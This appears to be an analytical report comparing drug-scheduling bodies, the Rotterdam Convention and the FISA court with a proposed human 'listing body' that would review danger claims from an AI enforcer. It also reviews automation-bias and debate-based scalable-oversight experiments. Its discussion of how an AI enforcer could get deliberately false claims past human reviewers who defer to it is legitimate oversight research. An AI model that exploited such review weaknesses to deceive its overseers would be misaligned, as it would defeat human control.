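Cannabis was very different. In January 2019 WHO sent the Commission eight recommendations, and members took almost two years to vote on them. UNODC (2020) counted more than 600 experts from over 100 countries at the preparatory meetings. UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020) lists the results on 2 December 2020 as follows.

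| Recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take cannabis and its resin out of Schedule IV, for especially harmful drugs with little medical use, but keep them in Schedule I | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
| Move dronabinol, a form of THC (the main intoxicant in cannabis), from the 1971 treaty to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Delete the separate entry for extracts and tinctures | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
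| Add a footnote exempting preparations that are mainly cannabidiol (CBD) with no more than 0.2 per cent THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |
| Four others that depended on moving dronabinol | – | – | – | Fell without a separate vote that day |

More than 50 countries already had medical cannabis programmes, so many members could compare WHO's claims with their own experience, though they didn't necessarily all vote on the evidence. Jelsma (2020), a researcher at the Transnational Institute, which campaigns for drug law reform, argued that the first recommendation was purely medical and that the Commission therefore had no right to contradict it. Twenty-five members voted against it. UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful* quotes some of their reasons. Chile cited links between cannabis and depression or psychotic symptoms, which is the kind of medical question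 the treaties leave to WHO. Japan mentioned both health and social effects, especially on young people, and members may consider social effects.

Members may have been best informed when they rejected the CBD footnote, the proposal that lost by the widest margin. Jelsma, who supported much of WHO's package, wrote a week before the vote that they had good reasons to reject it. WHO had explained that the footnote's 0.2 per cent THC limit applied to the dried plant used to make a product, not to the product itself. The limit also conflicted with those of some countries, which allowed up to 1 per cent, and even standardized seeds can give different THC levels depending on the weather and the time of harvest. The European Union planned to reject the footnote and ask WHO for a better one. Some of this useful knowledge came from hemp companies, which had money at stake and were lobbying for a higher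 limit.

Other members may not have understood the recommendations. Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz (2022), medical cannabis advocates who attended the meetings, defend the rejected recommendations in *WHO's first scientific review of medicinal Cannabis* as a simpler and more coherent system. They report that many other observers did not understand what most of the package was for.

WHO may also have adjusted its advice to what the Commission would accept. Its review found cannabis less harmful than most other drugs in Schedule I, according to Jelsma, yet WHO recommended keeping it there. Jelsma suspects WHO made a political calculation, since a proposal to remove cannabis could never have won a majority. Fear of rejection may discourage an adviser from making false claims, as in the earlier example of Panel B, but it may also discourage true claims that are unpopular.

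### Easier to add than to remove

*How Drug Control Policy and Practice Undermine Access to Controlled Medicines* (2017) finds that the Commission has rejected WHO's advice several times, particularly when WHO recognized the medical value of cannabinoids. The longest dispute was over dronabinol, which doctors use to treat nausea in patients with cancer or HIV.

*Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) traces the Commission's decisions on dronabinol. The Commission refused to relax controls on the drug in 1989 but agreed to in 1991. When WHO's experts later proposed a further relaxation, the head of UNODC asked WHO to reconsider, and the proposal never reached the Commission. A milder version reached it in 2007. The United States said the medical evidence was too weak and suggested deciding by consensus instead of a vote. The chair agreed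 after seeing "a lot of nodding". Hallam and colleagues attribute the American position to fear of sending the wrong signal about cannabis. WHO tried again, and members voted the proposal down in 2014, according to the Transnational Institute's *Key questions about the transfer of THC to the 1961 Single Convention*.

A government can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a vote on scheduling, but it cannot appeal a decision not to vote. The 2007 refusal was a decision not to vote, so it was harder to challenge than a refusal by vote.

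A listing body that behaved the same way would accept most new bans and resist most attempts to lift old ones. An enforcer that discovered its own mistake might then find the ban hard to undo.

The disagreement over ketamine was the reverse. Several governments wanted to control it because of recreational use, and so did the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance with the treaties and pressed for control. WHO advised against control in 2006 and again in 2012. Of 74 countries that answered its questionnaire, 70 used ketamine as a medicine, and in parts of the developing world it was often the only anaesthetic available.

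Sources disagree on whether the Commission can list a substance against WHO's advice. The UNODC guide says the 1971 treaty allows it, which Jelsma calls an error. The O'Neill Institute's *Scheduling Ketamine under the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971* treats whether WHO has a veto as an open legal question. Governments got around the dispute through Commission resolutions that encouraged countries to control ketamine under their own laws. WHO complained in a review that this had created international control in practice without any scientific assessment. At the March 2026 session, Kenya was still asking WHO to look at the drug.

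Governments also have financial power over their adviser. Hallam and colleagues describe how a WHO programme on drugs shrank from six staff to one shared post after its work on cocaine and cannabis displeased some states, especially the United States. The expert committee, which should meet at least every two years, once went six years without a meeting.

### Coca leaf and the vote that never happened

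Bolivia and Colombia asked WHO to review the coca leaf, which has been in Schedule I since 1961. People in the Andes have chewed and brewed the leaf for thousands of years. WHO acknowledged that this traditional use did not appear to pose a significant public health risk, but recommended no change because producers can easily and profitably turn the leaf into cocaine.

Under the 1961 treaty, members can only accept or reject a change. WHO had not proposed one, so members had nothing to vote on in March 2026. WHO nevertheless announced that the Commission had "confirmed" the committee's conclusion.

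Jelsma and Walsh, in *Coca Chronicles*, object to how WHO reached that conclusion. The researchers WHO hired had found no evidence of clinically meaningful harm to public health from coca leaf. WHO then chose fourteen other experts to make the recommendation, and excluded anyone from the Andean region or with expertise on coca in case they had fixed opinions. These experts relied on a rule about substances that are "convertible" into drugs. Jelsma and Walsh say this rule covers chemicals whose molecules a manufacturer alters, whereas cocaine is already in the leaf and only needs extracting. They calculate that making a kilogram of cocaine from Colombian tea bags would take about 700,000 bags and cost almost $90,000, while a kilogram sells wholesale in Europe for around $20,000.

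The tea bag figure applies only to the worry about a legal trade in coca products, but WHO was mainly concerned about farms that supply the illegal trade. Jelsma and Walsh reply that treaty rules on growing coca would remain in force even if the leaf came off the schedule. Jelsma also wrote or co-wrote much of the criticism over dronabinol and cannabis, so these accounts are closer to one independent source than to three.

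Whoever is right about coca, the Commission could not settle the question. WHO has similar control whether or not it recommends a change. By recommending no change for coca, it kept the matter from the only body that could have disagreed. The same thing happened in 2020, when nobody voted on whether cannabis should stay in Schedule I.

If only the enforcer could submit danger claims, it would decide which technologies the listing body discussed. It could also keep an old ban in place by never proposing to lift it. To prevent this, a charter could let a set number of members call a vote on any technology, listed or not, whatever the enforcer recommended.

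### Keeping the science away from the police

In the United States, by contrast, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, normally needs a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department before it can schedule a drug under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. The health department's findings on scientific and medical matters bind the DEA. If the health department recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA may not control it.

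Congress took the scientific question away from the agency that makes the arrests. An AI enforcer would be in almost the opposite position, because it would both supply the facts and enforce the ban.

The rule has an exception for emergencies. The DEA can put a drug in Schedule I for two years, and extend the order by one year, if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. It has to notify the health department and consider its comments, but the department can't veto the order. In February 2018 the DEA used this power on an entire class of chemicals related to fentanyl, many of which nobody had studied individually. Congress kept extending the order and made the class-wide ban permanent in July 2025.

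The marijuana case shows how much power remains with the agency that must act on the findings. In 2016 the DEA refused to move marijuana out of Schedule I, relying on the health department's view that it had no currently accepted medical use. In August 2023 the department reversed that view and recommended the less restrictive Schedule III. Much of the difference came from a new test of "accepted medical use", which gave weight to how many licensed practitioners were recommending marijuana to patients. The apparently scientific finding therefore depended partly on how "accepted medical use" was defined.

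The Justice Department's legal office advised in April 2024 that the health department's findings bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking begins, and deserve significant deference after that. The Justice Department proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III the next month and received about 43,000 public comments. In January 2025 an administrative judge cancelled the hearings while the parties argued over the DEA's conduct, so the change stalled without anyone at the DEA having to dispute the science. Marijuana was still in Schedule I that December, more than two years after the health department's recommendation, when President Trump ordered the attorney general to finish the process as quickly as the law allowed.

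### Chrysotile and the power of one objector

The Rotterdam Convention covers international trade in hazardous chemicals. Once a chemical is listed, exporters must respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept shipments, but the listing doesn't ban the chemical. The process starts only after countries in at least two regions of the world have restricted the chemical, so a danger claim comes with evidence from more than one government. A committee of government-appointed experts then reviews the case and recommends a decision, and the member countries decide by consensus.

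The committee has recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos. WHO's cancer agency classes all forms of asbestos as causes of cancer in humans, and the convention already lists the other five. Member countries first considered chrysotile in 2006 and had still not agreed to list it at their 2025 meeting. A few countries have blocked the listing each time, including Russia, Kazakhstan, India and Zimbabwe at various meetings. Canada also blocked it while it still had asbestos mines, then dropped its opposition in 2012. The objectors have generally argued that people can use chrysotile safely and that a listing would damage trade.

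They almost certainly had enough information, because chrysotile is among the most studied industrial hazards and countries that mine it know it well. Better evidence would probably not have changed the result.

The consensus rule lets even one interested country block a listing. If each of 160 countries had an independent 1 per cent chance of wanting to protect a given chemical, at least one would object 80 per cent of the time. Under a two-thirds rule, such objections would almost never prevent a listing. In 2023 several countries proposed allowing a three-quarters majority to list a chemical when consensus failed, but the proposal was not adopted.

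A listing body that required consensus would be very hard for an enforcer to capture, because one sceptical state could block any ban. But a state that profited from a dangerous technology could also block a ban on it.

### A court that hears one side

WHO and the Rotterdam committee publish their evidence, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret. Congress created the court in 1978 to rule on government requests to wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. Its eleven judges normally hear only from the government, which chooses the evidence, and the target doesn't know that the case exists. A listing body is in a very similar position when the evidence is too dangerous to share.

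The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected only 21 applications in the roughly 40 years before 2017, which had earned it a reputation as a rubber stamp. In 2017, it denied 26 of 1,614 applications in full and 50 in part.

Part of this jump comes from a change in counting. The government must usually send the court a draft at least a week before it wants a ruling, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). If the judge or the court's staff raise doubts, the government can amend or withdraw the draft before filing a final version. The Justice Department counts final applications, while the courts' own administrators count drafts. A 2015 law requires the count of drafts, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. So for most of the court's history, the public figures left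 out anything the government dropped before filing a final version.

In 2025, the government filed 254 final applications, but the Justice Department gives results only for the 250 that included electronic surveillance.

| Count for 2025 | Total | Granted as submitted | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed applications | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |
| Final applications that included electronic surveillance | 250 | 242 | 8 | None reported | 0 |

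Judges changed or refused 39 per cent of the proposed applications but only 3 per cent of those 250 final ones. Whether the court looks like a rubber stamp therefore depends on which figure is cited.

Judge James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021 and became its presiding judge in 2020, defended it at a privacy conference in March 2026. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports his estimate that judges send about 20 per cent of applications back for changes. A judge might ask how the government knows that the suspect, and not the suspect's wife, will be using a computer, or whether a suspicious contact was innocent. Boasberg also said that in a routine case against a suspected spy, "I'm just signing off", meaning the judge does not write an opinion.

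Boasberg's example questions are good, and a judge needs no training in espionage to ask them. But they all concern gaps a careful reader can see in the application. They would not reveal that the government had left something out or that a statement in the file was false.

### What the inspectors found in approved applications

The Justice Department's Inspector General tested this weakness by examining the evidence behind the applications. In the best-known case, the FBI obtained an order in October 2016 to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and renewed it three times. In December 2019 the Inspector General reported 17 significant errors or omissions across the four applications.

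The FBI had not told the court that Page had for years been an approved contact of another US agency, which made some of his dealings with Russians look more innocent. It had also left out that the main source for a set of damaging reports had told investigators things that cast doubt on those reports. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two orders were invalid.

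Four different judges had approved the applications. If each judge had an independent one-in-three chance of catching the problem, all four would miss it about 20 per cent of the time. But they all relied on the same incomplete file, so the later approvals added very little to the first. Dietrich and List describe this weakness in juries that share their evidence.

The Inspector General then examined a wider sample of 29 applications from eight field offices. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. In March 2020 the Inspector General reported that the FBI could not find this file for four of the applications, and that the other 25 all contained statements that were wrong or lacked support, with an average of about 20 problems each. By the time of a fuller report in September 2021, the government had told the court about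 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of the errors material.

Most of the errors were minor, and the audit does not show that judges approved many wiretaps they should have refused. Page's case may have been unusually bad. The sample also included only approved applications, so it cannot show whether the court rejects unsound applications more often than sound ones.

The inspectors found the mistakes because they could open the FBI's files and compare them with what it had told the judges. They did not need to know more about spying than the FBI did. A listing body could send inspectors to check an enforcer's claims the same way, provided the underlying records existed in a form that people could read and the enforcer could not alter.

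### What outside advocates changed

Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances, known as amici curiae, to argue points that the government would not raise. In 2018 some of them challenged the FBI's rules for searching a database of messages collected without individual warrants from foreigners abroad. The rules let agents search for Americans without recording which searches were about Americans or the reasons for them. Boasberg ruled that the rules were inadequate, and an appeals panel largely agreed in 2019. The FBI then had to record which searches were about Americans, and agents had to write down a reason before reading the contents of messages those searches found.

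A more recent example comes from *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a Volokh Conspiracy post that summarizes a federal privacy board's staff report. Under a 2024 law, amici now comment on the government's annual requests to continue the collection programme. When the government wanted to use the data to vet people entering the country, an amicus warned that this could expose the identities of Americans who had been in contact with them. In response, the court limited when the National Security Agency may pass on those names. The post suggests that the limit may go too far, because border officials might need to know that an applicant has ties to an American drug smuggler.

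In both cases the advocates changed a general rule, and the flaw was in procedures that the government had written down and shown them. They did not have to discover a hidden fact about a suspect, so their record is much weaker evidence of whether an advocate would have spotted the false picture of Carter Page. An advocate who saw only the application would probably have been no better able to spot it than the judges.

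### Telling blind approval, refusal and correction apart

The decisions alone are a poor guide to whether the reviewers could judge the claims. The Commission's 49–0 decisions and the four Page orders all gave the applicant what it wanted, but the Commission's members could compare WHO's claims with police seizures, hospital reports and results from their own laboratories, whereas the judges had no source besides the applicant. An approval is more likely to be blind when even a careful reader could not have learned that the claim was false.

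Refusals are easier to judge when the reviewer has to give a reason. The countries that rejected the CBD footnote could object to the 0.2 per cent figure and ask for a different one, and the court could tell the FBI exactly which records to keep, so the applicants knew what would make their proposals acceptable. But no new study of chrysotile would satisfy a government that wants to protect its mines. Self-interest alone is a weaker sign of a bad refusal, since the hemp industry had a stake in the CBD limit and still had a reasonable complaint about it.

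Some votes are ambiguous. Chile's medical objection to the cannabis proposal may have been sincere, though the treaty may have required it to accept WHO's finding. Members of a listing body could also reject a true danger claim in good faith because they trusted their own doctors or engineers more than the enforcer.

The surveillance court's figures also show why a listing body should not be reassured by how many claims it sends back. When a judge asks for more detail, the applicant learns what a convincing application looks like. A dishonest FBI agent can then write a better story instead of rechecking the facts as an honest agent would, and the court will count either application as modified.

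## Experiments on how people and groups follow machine advice

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an application approved by the surveillance court was sound. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting mistakes and counting how many a reviewer catches. Much of their work concerns automation bias, which can cause two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A listing body would make a commission error if it banned a harmless technology on the enforcer's word, and an omission error if it overlooked a dangerous technology because the enforcer never mentioned it.

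### Early flight simulator experiments

The research began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how people use automated aids in simulated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Half had an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. Skitka told these students that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges were always right.

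The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the others.

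On average, the students estimated that 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment tested whether another crew member would help. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who flew alone. Neither telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying "Verify" beside each one had a clear effect. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so a second person with nothing else to do might have helped more.

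Researchers have paid less attention to omission errors since then, but they remain a problem with newer systems. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some of its advice. Withholding advice reduced the harm from bad advice but increased false negatives, perhaps because clinicians took the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

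### Groups that had to agree

Unlike a cockpit crew, which divides up the work, a listing body would discuss each claim before ruling on it. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of discussion on 326 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether real criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several US states have used.

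Ninety-three participants worked alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chatroom and had to reach a consensus. Everyone first practised on cases and learned their outcomes, then judged six more for a bonus of 40 cents per correct answer.

| Result | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed with it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
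| Disagreed with it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Made a correct prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the algorithm more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The algorithm was right in only about 57 per cent of the cases in the pool, so accepting more bad advice mostly offset the gains from accepting more good advice.

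Individuals rejected 47 per cent of the wrong predictions and 37 per cent of the right ones, which gives a rough discrimination score of 0.10. Groups rejected 32 per cent of the wrong predictions and 24 per cent of the right ones, which gives 0.08. Discussion made people more willing to agree with the algorithm, but no better at telling when it was wrong.

The chat logs show possible reasons for this. Many groups began by discussing the algorithm's prediction, and some members reposted it so that nobody would forget it. Groups also used it as a tiebreaker. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

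Other groups overruled the algorithm. In one group, a member thought the decision "could go either way" until another pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups side with the algorithm when their members have weak and conflicting opinions, but reject it when somebody disagrees strongly. Groups that correctly overruled it were more confident than individuals who did so. Groups were also fairer by one measure. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points.

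The consensus rule probably made the tiebreaker more important, because a group could not move on until it agreed. A listing body would be less likely to use the enforcer as a tiebreaker if a majority could decide, or if a divided vote left the technology off the list, as happens with chemicals under the Rotterdam Convention.

Groups with more varied members relied on the algorithm less. Chiang and colleagues compared how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge had influenced each member's earlier predictions. The 13 groups whose members differed most on this agreed with the algorithm 60 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the other 79 groups. These 13 groups were no more accurate than the others, and in one test they were less fair, rating a Black defendant as less likely to reoffend than an otherwise identical white one. The results are tentative because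 there were only 13 such groups, but they are a reason not to treat lower reliance as a sign of better judgment.

Experiments on groups are still much rarer than experiments on individuals. Even *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studies pressure to conform, tests each participant alone with several AI advisers. The newer studies below also test people one at a time, so they show how a member of a listing body might judge a danger claim before discussing it with the other members.

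### Which mistakes people notice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors involving a misspelling or an invented number, and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were on the screen.

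Participants also rejected correct figures that they did not understand. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly. A listing body could have the same trouble with a danger claim. Its members would probably notice a number that did not match its source, but they might miss a flaw in the science or reject a sound argument because it looked odd.

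The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting them takes more effort. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, which made them reject fewer figures. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Members of a listing body might similarly become more reluctant to refuse a claim if refusing it required a long opinion and approving it required only a signature.

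People who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and more than half of the supposed AI figures included in the results were wrong, which would favour any sceptic. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence.

### Doctors with AI advice

Doctors are a better comparison for a listing body than online workers, because they have relevant training and are used to weighing evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with links to its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

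The advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or about 3 per cent. But in most of the other decisions, the doctor's first answer was already wrong or the AI was right. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer 17 times, or 35 per cent. The second figure is a better measure of how well doctors resist false advice, because the first would fall if the AI made fewer mistakes, even if doctors became no better at noticing them.

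When doctors thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The study did not assign supporting sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in other ways. Even so, the result is worrying for a body that would depend on evidence chosen by the enforcer, because a false claim with convincing references would be harder to resist than one with none.

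*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of how physicians respond to wrong AI advice. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six fictional cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group, and that group reasoned significantly worse. The training did not fully protect the physicians, but because all of them had taken it, the trial does not show how much it helped.

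Doctors also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial.

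Time pressure may make wrong advice more harmful. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Their performance generally improved with the AI, but wrong advice overturned a correct assessment about 7 per cent of the time. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and relied on it more when time was short. They had the same images either way, so urgency may affect how people use the evidence they already have, as well as leaving them less time to investigate, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

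### How much expertise protects

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives a reason to discount some of these results. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias. Four did not, and all four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. The few studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used online workers, who had little reason to care about the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Chiang and colleagues' experiment also used online workers predicting crime, so it may exaggerate how much a professional panel would defer.

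Direct comparisons suggest a more modest benefit. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online workers about 76 per cent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets at West Point switched to a wrong AI identification 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the general public.

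Wrong advice can also badly mislead experts on familiar work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

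Members of a listing body would be experts in some field, and a permanent body would gain experience judging danger claims. But the hardest claims would be about technologies nobody had built, so even a leading virologist might be more like the inexperienced radiologists than the experienced ones.

### A trial in a bail court

Most of these experiments used invented or past cases, so the decisions affected no one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) instead studied 1,891 real bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge had to decide whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a promise to return. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predicted the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, and recommended one of the two options. The judge saw this recommendation only in randomly chosen cases.

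In Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 76 per cent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore seems to have changed some decisions, but the judge still went against it about a quarter of the time, usually to be more lenient.

Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Always following it would have been worse, because more people who would not have committed a new crime would have had to post cash bail. These are interim results from one county, and the PSA is a simple formula based on age and criminal history. Still, the results show that a person legally responsible for a decision does not always slip into approving what a machine recommends.

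Bail decisions are hard to evaluate for the same reason as successful bans. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Random assignment let the researchers estimate whether the recommendations reduced the judge's errors without knowing the total number of errors. Applying the method to bans would require many comparable decisions, and people would have to be able to observe and survive the harms from unlisted technologies.

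### When following the machine makes sense

People can accept wrong advice without being biased. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies that define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Under this definition, accepting any wrong advice counts as over-reliance. But someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and whose adviser is nearly always right, does best to accept everything, even though each wrong answer they accept would count as over-reliance.

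The results from Chiang and colleagues show how much depends on the adviser's accuracy. Suppose reviewers judged 1,000 danger claims, 50 of them false, and accepted right and wrong advice at the rates found in that experiment.

| Reviewer | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | About 27 | About 352 | 378 |
| Group | 34 | 228 | 262 |
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |

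The groups' greater willingness to agree barely affected their accuracy with COMPAS, but with an adviser this accurate it would prevent more than 100 mistakes. Approving everything would prevent far more. Real reviewers would presumably reject fewer claims from such an adviser, but they would do better than approving everything only if they rejected very few true claims.

Similarly, in the dermatology study, the AI was right about 87 per cent of the time on the questions that three physicians rated, so doctors who had copied every answer would probably have done better than the 82.6 per cent they achieved with its help. But in the bail court, the judge was right not to follow every recommendation. Neither the doctors nor the judge could have known from the advice alone whether to follow all of it. They needed some record of how often the machine was right.

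Skitka's flight simulator experiment gives clearer evidence of bias, because the students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. They therefore had no good reason to follow the aid when it contradicted the gauges. A listing body would show the same bias if it approved a claim that a reliable independent test had already contradicted, but not if it merely approved a claim it had no means of checking.

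### From these experiments to a listing body

The machines in these experiments ranged from the PSA, which was less accurate than the judge it advised, to language models that scored well above doctors working alone. A far more capable enforcer would give people stronger reasons to defer, and its honest mistakes would be rarer. But its accuracy would not protect against a deliberately false claim. Reviewers would have to notice the falsehood themselves, and in several of these experiments people were poor at this even when they had the necessary knowledge.

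*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify. This effect is likely to carry over to an AI enforcer's danger claims, because a claim about an unbuilt technology would be much harder to verify than a mammogram or an emissions table.

Most participants had minutes to decide and nobody to help them. A listing body might do better because it could spend months on a claim and send inspectors to check the records behind it, though it would lose most of this advantage in an emergency.

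The groups in Chiang and colleagues' experiment were also anonymous strangers who met once, whereas members of a permanent body would learn whose judgment to trust. This might help a well-informed dissenter persuade the others, but members might also become reluctant to challenge a respected colleague who sided with the enforcer.

The fear of being wrong may matter most, but these experiments hardly test it. A participant who wrongly rejected the advice about a defendant lost 40 cents. A member of a listing body who rejected a true danger claim might share the blame for millions of deaths, while one who approved a false claim might only deprive the world of a technology that few people would miss.

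## Tests of weaker judges ruling on stronger AI systems

Members of a listing body will often have to judge danger claims without the kind of experience that lets a dermatologist check an AI's diagnosis. Researchers in a field called scalable oversight create this situation on purpose. They give a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, a question it cannot answer well alone, let a stronger AI argue about the answer, and count how often the judge gets it right.

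Most of these experiments use one of two designs. In "consultancy", a single adviser argues to the judge for an answer the researchers chose, which is wrong about half the time. In "debate", two advisers argue for opposite answers. The judge in consultancy resembles a listing body that hears only the enforcer, and the judge in debate resembles one that also hears a rival.

Designers would not build an enforcer that was wrong half the time, but this rate makes the results easy to interpret. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would be right 50 per cent of the time. If *a* is the judge's accuracy, discrimination is 2*a* − 1, so 50 per cent accuracy means zero discrimination and 75 per cent means 0.5.

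### The first experiments

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about stories the judges had not read, with help from advisers who had read them. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two human advisers and 74 per cent after hearing only one. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

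In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the advisers. Human judges were 88 per cent accurate with debate and 60 per cent accurate without help. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges who heard a single adviser agreed with it more when it was a stronger model, and became less accurate as a result. This finding is a small-scale example of the objection to the listing body.

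Debate may have worked so well partly because the debaters could show the judge passages from a hidden text. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested judges who could see the whole problem but were less capable than the debaters, and the gains from debate were smaller and less consistent. A listing body reviewing an AI enforcer's claims would usually lack both the enforcer's evidence and its skill.

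### Contested facts

Two later experiments are closer to danger claims, because they used scientific questions on which people already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge questions such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, and one disputed point was whether it raises safety concerns.

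| Experiment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The starting accuracies in the second experiment are low because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

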